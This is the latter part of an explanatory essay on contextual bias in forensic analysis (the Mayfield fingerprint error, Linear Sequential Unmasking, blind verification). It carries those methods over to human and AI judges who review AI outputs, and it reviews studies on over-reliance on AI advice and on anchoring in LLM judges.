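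An invented example shows what this order prevents. Suppose that at one location the sample contains alleles 12, 14 and 15, and a faint trace that could be allele 17 or just noise. Everyone has two alleles at each location, and the victim's are 12 and 15. If the trace is real, the attacker has 14 and 17. If it is noise, and the test may have missed one of the attacker's alleles, the attacker could be anyone with a 14. An analyst who knows that the suspect has 14 and 17 may accept the trace as real. If the suspect has 14 and 18 instead, the same analyst may dismiss the trace and assume the test missed the 18, so either suspect would remain a possible source.

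The statistics would also be misleading. If 10% of the alleles in the population are 14s and 20% are 17s, then 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4% of people have both. But an analyst who adapts the reading to the suspect would include anyone with a 14, which is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of people. Quoting 4% would make a coincidental match at this location seem almost five times rarer than it is. An analyst who follows the procedure must choose a reading before knowing which one fits the suspect.

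Krane and colleagues argue that the procedure is feasible because laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect whenever they search a DNA database for an unknown person. Analysts can still change their first interpretation after seeing a suspect's profile, but they must document the change.

### The FBI's linear method

The FBI made a similar change for fingerprints after the Mayfield error. Under the revised rules, which the Justice Department's Inspector General describes in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the examiner traces the latent print ridge by ridge, decides whether it has enough reliable detail for an identification, and documents this analysis before looking at any known print.

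If the examiner later relies on a feature they didn't mark in the first analysis, they must mark it on a second photograph, so that the original record still shows what they saw before the comparison. The FBI also tightened its rules on explaining differences between two prints. An examiner who attributes a difference to distortion must now point to physical signs of it, such as misaligned or unusually thick ridges.

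The rules do not require examiners to give less weight to features they noticed only after seeing the known print, although the training materials urge caution. A reviewer can see that the examiner's reading changed, but the examiner can still use the changed reading to support an identification.

### Linear Sequential Unmasking

Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought that documenting changes was not enough, because a documented change can still be a biased one. But they didn't want to forbid all changes either, since a clear known print can alert an examiner to a real mistake. Their version, Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU), keeps the same order but limits later changes. They suggest several ways to do this:

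- The laboratory could cap the number of changes, for example as a proportion of the features in the first analysis.
- It could let examiners add features but not delete any.
- It could make the rule depend on how confident the examiner was at first.

Under the third option, examiners rate their confidence in each part of the first analysis, perhaps by marking features green if they are certain, yellow if they are less certain and red if they are questionable. Later changes to a red feature are easy to justify because the first reading was tentative. Changes to a green feature are more suspicious, so the laboratory could forbid them or require a second examiner to review them blind.

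The ratings can also show early on when the risk of bias is higher. If an examiner marks much of a latent print as uncertain, the suspect's print has more room to influence the reading. Dror and colleagues suggest that several examiners could then analyse the latent print separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print. This would also discourage examiners from marking everything as uncertain just to stay free to revise their readings later.

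In the Mayfield case, a ban on changes would have preserved four of the first examiner's correct readings and one mistake. A rule against deletions would have protected less, because he could still have added features he noticed only after seeing Mayfield's print. The 2015 proposal doesn't recommend one of these options over the other or report a test of them.

### Why even relevant information needs an order

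Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU) was designed for comparisons, such as of two fingerprints or handwriting samples. It doesn't fit work like an autopsy, where there may be nothing to compare. It also addresses only bias, but experts can be inconsistent even when they aren't biased. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fingerprint experts changed their conclusion 10% of the time when they re-examined the same prints.

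In 2021 Dror and Kukucka extended the method to any forensic decision. Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E) puts all the information in a case in order by three criteria:

- Biasing power is how strongly the information could push the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

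Examiners start with whatever information is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, Dror recommends that a detective look at camera recordings before reading eyewitness testimony. Both are relevant, but the testimony is more open to interpretation and could affect what the detective sees in the recording.

The order matters because early impressions tend to persist. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors tended to stick to their tentative verdicts. LSU-E is meant to base the first impression on the best evidence, but it doesn't remove this kind of anchoring, so a laboratory that puts the wrong item first could make matters worse.

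### The Mayfield case on a worksheet

Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet to help laboratories apply LSU-E. For each piece of information, the user records what it is and where it came from, then rates its biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Lower ratings are better. The user then explains the ratings and describes how to limit any harm.

The table below applies the researchers' general suggested ratings to five pieces of information from the Mayfield case, which they use as an example. The first two remedies come from their worked example, and the others follow from their general advice.

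| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | What the laboratory should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent print from the bag | 1 | 3 | 1 | Have the examiner analyse and document it before anything else |
| Ranked list from the computer search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Have another analyst run the search and shuffle the list, and reveal the ranks and scores after the first decision |
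| Mayfield's known print | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show it only after the examiner has documented the latent print |
| First examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold it from the verifier |
| Mayfield's religion and legal work | 4 | 4 | 5 | Remove it from the examiners' file |

These ratings are only starting points. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say that subjectivity could be as high as 5 for a poor-quality sample, so the blurred Madrid print should probably be rated higher than 3. An examiner who changes a decision after seeing the computer's ranks and scores has to document and justify the change.

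The FBI's examiners identified Mayfield before they learned about his religion and legal work, so some of the precautions in the table would not have prevented the original error. The most relevant one is documenting the latent print before looking at the suspect's prints.

The worksheet has no formula for combining the ratings. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories could set cut-offs and never show examiners anything rated above them, but they don't say what the cut-offs should be. A cut-off based on biasing power alone would not work, because a laboratory that withheld everything rated 4 or more would withhold the suspect's print, which examiners need for the comparison. Any cut-off would also have to take relevance into account, and people often disagree about what is relevant.

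### Case managers

Someone has to read the case file to decide what an examiner should see. Krane and colleagues give this job to a case manager, a qualified person who knows the circumstances and chooses what to test and how. The analyst who interprets the results receives only what the task requires. This arrangement lets context inform the choice of tests without influencing the interpretation, as long as the case manager doesn't reveal anything more to the analyst. Krane and colleagues suggest a formal "information firewall" between the two roles.

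The Dutch national police use a similar system for fingerprint searches. According to Gibb and Riemen, only the examiner who assesses a print's quality and decides how much effort to put into the search knows the context. For example, a print in blood outside an apartment gets more effort than one on the inside of its front door. Other examiners see little more than a case number, an identifier for the print and the name of the unit that submitted it. They also don't work on cases from their own region.

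A case manager might also need to rewrite the request itself. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that some firearms examiners receive forms with the request "match these bullets to this gun". An examiner can infer from that wording which answer the police expect, even if the form contains no information about the suspect.

### Blind verification

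In blind verification, a second examiner checks the evidence without knowing what the first one concluded. In the FBI's ordinary verification, the verifier receives the first examiner's notes and knows which finger to look at. The FBI calls both kinds "independent". Scurich and Albright object to calling non-blind checks independent, because the word suggests that two people reached the same answer separately.

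If a laboratory verifies only identifications, a blinded verifier can still guess the first examiner's answer, because any print sent for verification must already have been identified. An internal FBI review team therefore recommended mixing decoy prints into the packages sent to verifiers, with some packages containing no match at all. FBI staff tried to make suitable decoys but found it difficult and time-consuming.

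The FBI decided to use blind verification mainly when a case produced just one conclusion, whether an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Because exclusions and inconclusive results are included, a verifier can't assume the first examiner found a match. A supervisor chooses a verifier from a different team. The verifier receives unmarked photographs instead of images from the computer search. Examiners told the Office of the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the original conclusions.

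The FBI now does both an ordinary and a blind verification when examiners identify only one print in a case, but usually only an ordinary one when they identify several. It chose this compromise to protect against the riskiest errors without slowing down all its casework.

### Evidence line-ups

When an examiner receives only one print from the crime scene and one from the suspect, the pairing suggests that they match. An evidence line-up weakens that suggestion by adding prints from people who could not have left the crime scene print. Stewart and Kukucka propose a similar step for computer-generated lists, which is to add impossible candidates.

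When a line-up contains an innocent suspect's print and five of these fillers, and all six look equally similar to the latent print, an examiner who wrongly declares a match has only a one-in-six chance of picking the suspect. So if examiners pick fillers ten times in a thousand such line-ups, they have probably picked an innocent suspect about twice.

This protection depends on the fillers resembling the crime-scene print as closely as the suspect's does. A computer search selected Mayfield because his print was very similar, so examiners could easily have ruled out five random fillers and still picked him. Finding equally good fillers takes time, which makes line-ups hard to use in every case.

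### Direct tests of the remedies

Quigley-McBride (2020), in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, tested line-ups in two experiments with fingerprint novices. In both, the line-ups reduced the effect of suggestive information and the number of false matches to innocent people. In the second experiment, they also reduced false matches when used only at the verification stage, which would cost a laboratory much less.

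Line-ups may reduce bias partly by making people more cautious, which is how Quigley-McBride and colleagues explain the reduction. Before deciding that line-ups improve accuracy, a laboratory would need to test practising examiners and know how many true matches they miss because of this caution.

The best evidence on blind verification comes from real firearms cases. In *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues, 2020), the odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so if non-blind verifiers disagreed in 2% of cases, blind verifiers would disagree in about 9%.

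Scurich and Albright report that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second, which suggests that some non-blind verifiers were deferring to their colleagues. The finding doesn't show that blind verifiers were more accurate, because nobody knew the right answers in these cases. If blind verifiers dispute nine of every hundred conclusions, the first examiner might be wrong in four and the verifier in five. A disagreement is still a useful warning that the evidence is unclear, as long as the laboratory investigates it.

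Non-blind verification has failed to catch some errors. In a 2023 proficiency test, firearms examiners wrongly matched three difficult bullets to a gun in 19% of their answers. One examiner who made this mistake said a colleague who knew the conclusion had verified it. In a 2024 case in Rhode Island, three examiners matched cartridge cases that had visibly come from different types of gun, and according to Scientific American, non-blind verification made the problem worse. These examples don't show how often blind verifiers would have caught the mistakes.

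There is less direct evidence for withholding case information or changing its order. The experiment by Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues found no benefit from removing irrelevant details. The case for LSU rests mostly on research showing that suspects' prints and other context can influence examiners. Dror and colleagues also cite a false identification in an FBI study, where the examiner substantially changed the first analysis after seeing the known print. That is consistent with bias, but it doesn't show that limiting such changes would reduce errors overall.

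No experiment described here compares the final error rates of examiners who do and don't follow LSU or LSU-E. When the worksheet came out, Quigley-McBride told CSAFE, the US research centre that funded it, that the team still hoped to find laboratories that would test its effectiveness in their work. A later CSAFE summary, *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), calls LSU-E effective at any point in an analyst's workflow but gives no trial results. The claim also seems doubtful because a worksheet introduced late in the workflow can't change the order in which the analyst has already seen information.

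The FBI's record since the change is encouraging but weak evidence. Its laboratory told the Inspector General in 2011 that it knew of no errors in its fingerprint reports since the Mayfield case. But the Mayfield error was discovered only because the Spanish police found the real source of the print, which rarely happens. A better sign is that FBI examiners now report occasional disagreements with colleagues, which was extremely unusual before. The FBI changed several rules and its office culture at the same time, so the effect of the linear method can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

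### How widely laboratories use these methods

Quigley-McBride wrote in 2020 that laboratories did not consistently use any of the procedures researchers recommended. Two years later, Quigley-McBride and colleagues reported that a growing number of laboratories used Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU), but that few had published how they did it. They cite examples from firearms examination, bloodstain pattern analysis and the study of insects on bodies. The definition in NIST's forensic dictionary entry, *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)*, comes from a standard for document examiners. None of these sources gives the share of laboratories that follow the method.

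Laboratories may gain credibility from these methods before anyone knows how well they work. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony after learning that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. They see this as a reason for laboratories to use the worksheet. But the extra trust is justified only if the procedures make the testimony more reliable.

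### Objections and replies

The lack of evidence was already an objection in 2008, when the biologist Jeffrey Wells published a response to Krane and colleagues. He agreed that a suspect's profile shouldn't influence how analysts interpret a crime sample, but pointed out that nobody knew how often it did, and that laboratories adopting the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped.

Krane and colleagues replied that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune to an effect found in many other settings. Scientists in other fields routinely use blind procedures when they rely on subjective judgement, without first proving that each laboratory is biased. This is a good argument for adopting an easy precaution, but it doesn't address the second half of Wells's objection.

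Another critic, Brent Ostrum, checked the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited in their reply. Several tested only students, and a study of 180 mental health experts found no statistically significant bias. In the two small experiments with qualified fingerprint examiners, contextual information mostly moved them towards excluding a suspect instead of identifying one. Later research has strengthened the evidence that context can bias examiners but has done less to show which remedies work.

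Workload is a stronger objection to some measures than to others. Documenting the crime-scene evidence first adds some paperwork. A case manager or a blind verifier takes up another qualified person's time, which is harder to arrange in a small laboratory where everyone hears about the same cases. The FBI decided to limit blind verification, and Quigley-McBride proposed saving line-ups for the verification stage. Both approaches reduce the workload but provide less protection.

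Experts also disagree about the right order for examining evidence. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse, given a video of the police interview, a word-for-word transcript and a statement from the suspect. Nineteen would read the transcript first, then watch the video, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the video first, then read the transcript, then the suspect's statement, which is the order Otgaar and colleagues think LSU-E implies.

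Those who put the video first considered it the most accurate record. Some of the others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. Both groups could claim to be following LSU-E, because the video may be both the more objective source and the more biasing one, and LSU-E doesn't specify which criterion should take priority. A laboratory could make its experts more consistent by imposing a single order, but a bad order would give them all the same bias.

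Revealing information in the wrong order could also keep something essential from the examiner. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re*, discuss the death of George Floyd, whom a police officer killed by kneeling on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist declined to watch the video before the autopsy. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for the investigation, and that nobody should hide them at any stage. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no obvious injury to Floyd's airway, so a pathologist who didn't know about the restraint could have given the drug and the disease too much weight.

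This dispute is more about how to apply LSU-E than whether to use it. Dror and Kukucka had themselves used the Floyd case as an example of how revealing some information late could impede an investigation. Freeman and Strömmer accept that delaying other facts, such as the race of the people involved, may be appropriate.

One proposal is for examiners to identify the facts most likely to bias them by imagining those facts changed. In the example given, a large Black man who is not a police officer kneels on the neck of a slight white woman with fentanyl in her blood. If a pathologist would call her death a homicide and leave out the fentanyl, but would judge George Floyd's death differently, then the identities of the people involved are distorting the judgement. The test takes little effort and needs no second examiner, but it relies on examiners to predict their own reactions honestly, and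 they tend to think they are immune to bias.

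## What would sequential unmasking look like when an AI assists the judge?

When an AI assists a judge, the output being judged is like the crime-scene print, and the assistant's critique and verdict are like the information a forensic laboratory would withhold at first. The protocol below is a proposal based on forensic practice. Researchers have tested some of its steps separately, but no experiment described here has tested the whole sequence.

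### A proposed protocol

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Forth Bridge opened and who designed it. The chatbot answers, "The Forth Bridge opened to trains in 1882. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it." The date is wrong, but the designers are right. An assistant has written a critique that makes one true point and one false point.

| Stage | What the judge sees | What the judge records |
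| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The question and the answer | No fault found, 60% sure. The date seems plausible. A reliable source with another opening date would change the verdict. |
| 2 | Sources on the bridge, including a museum page that gives 1890 | Faulty, 95% sure. The museum page contradicts the date. Another source confirms the designers. |
| 3 | Critique: "confuses the start of work with the opening" and "Thomas Bouch designed the bridge" | Faulty, 97% sure. The first point is right. The second is wrong, because Bouch designed an earlier bridge that was abandoned. |
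| 4 | The assistant's verdict: "Inaccurate, two faults", with 90% confidence | No change. |

The order follows LSU-E by starting with the least biasing and most objective information. A judge who read the critique first might have confirmed its point about the date and then accepted its point about Bouch without checking it.

At the first stage, the judge also writes down what would change the verdict, as in sequential unmasking for DNA. "Cannot tell" is an acceptable answer. At the second stage, the evidence should come from a search for material on both sides, so that the assistant's choice of quotations doesn't steer the judge.

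Holding back the evidence as well would be a mistake. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared AI judges with and without access to the source document. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faulty items and on sound ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score without the document was 0.587, and the worst with it was 0.775. It can be hard to predict what else a judge needs. The researchers expected judges without the document to become less accurate when the question was removed, but in that test their balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790.

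At the third stage, the judge sees one point of the critique at a time and marks it as confirmed, refuted or impossible to check. A point that the judge can't check should not change the verdict by itself, but it could be a reason to send the output to a second judge.

The developer should leave out the fourth stage if someone will later combine the judge's verdict with the assistant's, but could include it if the judge makes the final decision and the assistant is usually right.

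Software would lock each entry and record any change below it, with the time, the reason and the item that prompted the change. The developer could then use the final verdict to accept or reject the output, and the first verdict to estimate how often people and the assistant disagree when neither has influenced the other. That estimate is sound only if the assistant writes its critique without seeing the judge's first verdict.

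| Part of the protocol | What researchers have tested |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict before any AI help | Tested on many tasks, with mixed results |
| Evidence without the assistant's reasoning or verdict | Tested on fact-checking, where the benefit disappeared once judges had practice |
| Critique after a first verdict | Tested only in part, usually mixed with other advice |
| Assistant's verdict last or never | Researchers have compared displays with and without a verdict, but not a verdict revealed after evidence and critique |
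| Locked notes and logged changes | A related method tested on AI judges, but not on assisted people |

### Deciding before or after the AI's advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported an influential early test. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw the advice with an explanation. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept advice. These participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to see it.

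The table gives results for finding the right ingredient among the 199 participants the researchers analysed, with the three forcing designs combined.

| | Right, all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% | not applicable |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

On tasks the AI got wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately scored 41 points lower than people who had no AI, and those who used a forcing design scored 22 points lower. The forcing designs therefore removed almost half of the over-reliance without reducing overall accuracy. But the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer first works better than a 30-second delay.

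Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested designs for people checking an AI's work on writing tasks. The "Assumptions" design led to significantly less over-reliance than the "WhatIf" design, but neither differed significantly from using no forcing design.

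The most direct comparison of human-first and AI-first work is a randomised trial with 70 doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had them diagnose difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group answered alone, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two views, and then kept or revised their answers.

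Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% before they had any AI help. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

This result counts against a rule that people should always decide first, but it doesn't show that letting the AI go first is safer. The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors could have improved just by agreeing with it more, and the trial compared total scores without separating out the cases where the AI was wrong. When doctors went first, the AI's input raised their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

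The trial also showed that an assistant that sees the judge's first view can repeat it, and the judge may take the agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where it received those answers, its list of diagnoses still included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time. When it received none, its list included all three diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time.

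Order had a clearer effect in an experiment on shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and people rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 points when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

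Part of that difference is reasonable, since a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews. There was no right answer, so the experiment can't show which order led to better judgements. But the experiment supports showing people the evidence before the assistant's account of it. It also suggests why the protocol needs a log. The summary influenced people more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16%.

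Putting the assistant's verdict last may weaken anchoring without removing it. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing background information and an arbitrary number. On average, their estimates covered 51% of the distance from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came last. If the true value were 100 and the arbitrary number 20, that would mean estimates of about 61 and 74.

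### What a first verdict costs

A single extra step may add only a modest amount of time. Doctors in the trial took 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, but the difference was not significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. A four-stage protocol would take longer. If paid raters had to complete it within their old quota, they might rush the first stage, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence that people anchor more strongly on AI suggestions when they have less time.

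People can also become attached to their first view. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 80% of the time. A first verdict may therefore protect people from the assistant's errors partly by making them less willing to accept any correction.

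Confidence seems to strengthen this attachment. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people took the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident. The relationship held after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right, so even unjustified confidence made people resist the AI's answer. The sample had only 27 participants. A judge who records "no fault found, 60% confident" instead of just "no fault found" may find it easier to change their mind, though the study didn't test this.

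Some judges can't form a useful first view of the hardest outputs. In one of the ten datasets, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. They were right 51% of the time, which is about chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If such a judge had to give a verdict first, it would be a guess, which the judge might then defend. Recording a guess doesn't guarantee independence either. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study gave a first probability and still deferred to the model.

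For these outputs, the judge could answer "cannot tell" and list what would settle the question. A judge without legal training checking an answer about contract law might write, "Find out whether a verbal promise is enough here." The judge then knows what to look for in the evidence before getting the assistant's guidance. If a large share of first entries are "cannot tell", the developer also learns that these judges are not providing an independent check and that it needs different judges.

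### Combining separate ratings

A developer can keep the human and AI ratings separate, so that no one has to resist the assistant and learn from it at the same time. Berger and colleagues tested a hybrid method in which a person and an AI each decide alone. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The researchers simulated it by pairing decisions that people had already made without help. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It did worse than advice that came with an explanation in three comparisons, all on the hotel reviews, where the second person's tie-break was little better than chance.

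Separate ratings were more accurate than advice overall, and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. But they were 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, which is a weakness that matters for oversight. The rule is equivalent to a majority vote among the AI and two people, so when the AI is wrong, the result is right only if both people are.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80%, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that people who disagree with the AI respond to its advice as people did in Berger and colleagues' data.

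| | AI right | AI wrong | All items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One person who decides, then sees the AI's answer | 80% | 56% | 75% |
| Two people and the AI, by majority | 91% | 49% | 83% |

In the last row, accuracy on the AI's errors falls from 70% to 49%, although nobody has seen the AI's answer. This would count as a large loss on a measure of over-reliance, but it comes from the voting rule rather than from bias. The developer can therefore calculate the loss in advance and change the rule, for example by sending every disagreement to an expert with time to investigate. The human ratings also remain independent, so the developer can use them to find out where the AI goes wrong.

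Even this version can't catch errors that the first person and the AI both make, because it accepts their shared answer without further review.

### Judging a random share without help

A developer that wants to keep assisted review can have people judge a random share of outputs without the assistant and compare their judgments with the assisted ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) recommends this kind of baseline.

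Suppose judges review 10,000 outputs a month, and the developer picks 500 at random for unaided review. The unaided judges reject 12% of theirs, and the assisted judges reject 8% of the rest. The assistant is then lowering the rejection rate by about four percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly three points. This comparison doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. To find out, the developer could give the same outputs to both assisted and unaided judges and have experts settle the cases where they disagree.

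*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared reviewers of court documents who had AI assistance with reviewers who did not. It counted the cases in which assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation but unassisted reviewers got the answer right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they adopted fewer errors from the AI than it helped them avoid.

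A random sample is less useful for measuring over-reliance when the assistant is very accurate. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of outputs, a sample of 500 contains about 25 of its errors, and accuracy measured on 25 items could be off by 20 points in either direction. The developer would have to add outputs with faults that the assistant is known to miss.

The audit also checks the protocol. Judges who know that evidence and a critique are coming may put little effort into their first verdict. If they do, their first verdicts should be less accurate than those of judges who expect no help.

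### Does an AI judge avoid the problem?

Irrelevant information can influence AI judges too, so replacing a human judge with an AI one may not avoid bias. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models released in 2024 and 2025 to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from values below the pass mark of 4.

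Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, previous scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. The model seems to have treated any previous failing score as a sign that something was wrong, whereas human anchoring usually pulls an estimate towards a particular number.

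The researchers then used real decisions from a system that checks whether marketing messages follow the rules. They gave GPT-4.1 a set of 222 messages that an earlier AI had misclassified. Without the earlier label, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.6%). With the label and the revision details, it corrected 25 (11.3%), a 48% drop. Describing the task as a revision without giving the label did not lower the correction rate (23.0%), which suggests that the label or the attempt number caused the drop.

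They also took 219 messages that the earlier AI had classified correctly and gave GPT-4.1 a false earlier label for each. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label. When shown the false label, it switched to it on 17 of those 167 (10.18%). Every earlier label in these tests was wrong by design, so the figures measure the harm from wrong labels, not the average effect of showing earlier labels, some of which would be right.

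Telling the model to ignore the information worked only sometimes. On the marketing messages, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy, although seven correct judgements still switched to the false label. On a scoring task, the same warning did not reduce the effect, and asking the model to reason step by step made it larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to remove irrelevant information, which forensic scientists also recommend for people.

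Such information can get into a prompt by accident. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) used AI raters to score models' written answers about short clips and compared the results with published human averages. An audit found that the prompt had given the raters the human average for each clip as a target, which no human rater had seen. This raised the scores and made the comparison partly circular, so the researchers reran the ratings without the averages.

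*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined the reasons that AI judges give for their verdicts. Five small models compared pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, a single model had written both summaries with the same content, and the researchers labelled one as the work of an AI and the other as the work of an older, simpler program. The labels affected the judges' verdicts, and they substantially changed the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. This suggests that the judges were partly making up their reasons.

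The researchers' remedy, "Proof-Before-Preference", has three steps. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores the summaries from the notes alone. Finally, it adds up the scores to reach a verdict. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. With the remedy, they changed it 5% to 22% of the time.

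This is the closest existing test of the protocol's first stage, but the remedy is evidence-first rather than blind. The labels are in the prompt while the judge writes its notes, so they could bias the notes before they are locked. Resistance to change is also useful only if the first verdict was sound, and there is some sign that it was. Without labels, judges using the remedy called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, which is the right answer for two summaries with the same content, while judges who gave a direct verdict almost never did. But the paper gives no margins of error, and direct verdicts moved towards true labels and hardly at all towards false ones, which is hard to explain if the judges simply followed labels.

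People can't forget a verdict they have seen, but a developer can run two separate copies of an AI judge, one with the assistant's critique and one without. The difference between their verdicts is the effect of the critique on that output, and the developer can measure it for every output instead of a small sample. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, though, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

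### The missing experiment

Researchers have compared showing judges an AI's help before and after they give their own verdict, and have tested AI critiques, but they haven't measured whether giving a verdict first protects human judges from a false critique. An experiment could measure this by varying the critique, the output being judged, and whether judges see the critique before or after their first verdict.

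| | True critique | False critique | No critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output with a known fault | Names the fault | Misses the fault and alleges one that isn't there | Nothing shown |
| Faultless output | Reports that it found no fault | Alleges a fault that isn't there | Nothing shown |

Half the judges in each cell would see the critique together with the output, and the other half would record a verdict before seeing the critique, making 12 groups. In the cells with no critique, judges who record a first verdict would get a second look at the output with nothing added. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, and without this comparison the researchers might attribute those changes to the critique.

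The faulty and faultless outputs should be as alike as possible. Researchers could take solutions in which experts have marked an error, then correct that error to make the faultless versions. Other experts would need to check the corrected versions for remaining faults. The false critiques should be real mistakes by AI critics, matched to the true critiques in length, detail and tone. If the researchers wrote deliberately weak ones, judges could reject them without looking at the output.

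Judges should mark whether an output has a fault and where it is. Otherwise, a judge who rejects a faulty output because of a false critique would count as correct. Most of the critiques each judge sees should be true, as they would be with a good assistant, because judges who find that half are false will soon stop believing any of them.

The main result would compare the harm and benefit of critiques under each order. The harm is how much more often judges reject faultless outputs when given a false critique than when given none. The benefit is how much more often they detect real faults when given a true critique. The figures below are invented.

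| | Critique shown with the output | Verdict recorded first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faultless outputs rejected: no critique / false critique | 10% / 30% | 10% / 20% |
| Harm | 20 points | 10 points |
| Real faults found: no critique / true critique | 50% / 80% | 50% / 75% |
| Benefit | 30 points | 25 points |

Suppose 800 of every 1,000 outputs are sound, and the critic alleges a false fault in each sound output and points out the real fault in each of the other 200. Recording a verdict first would then prevent 80 wrong rejections and let through 10 more faults. That would be worthwhile unless missing a fault is more than eight times as bad as rejecting a sound output. If the harm were the same under both orders, recording a verdict first would take time and give no protection.

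To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in harm like this one, the researchers would need about 430 verdicts in each group. That comes to roughly 5,200 in all, or about 260 judges with 20 outputs each. The true number would be higher, because verdicts from the same judge or on the same output tend to be alike, and because the researchers would need extra true critiques to keep the assistant credible. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues used more judges than this, so a large developer could run this test.
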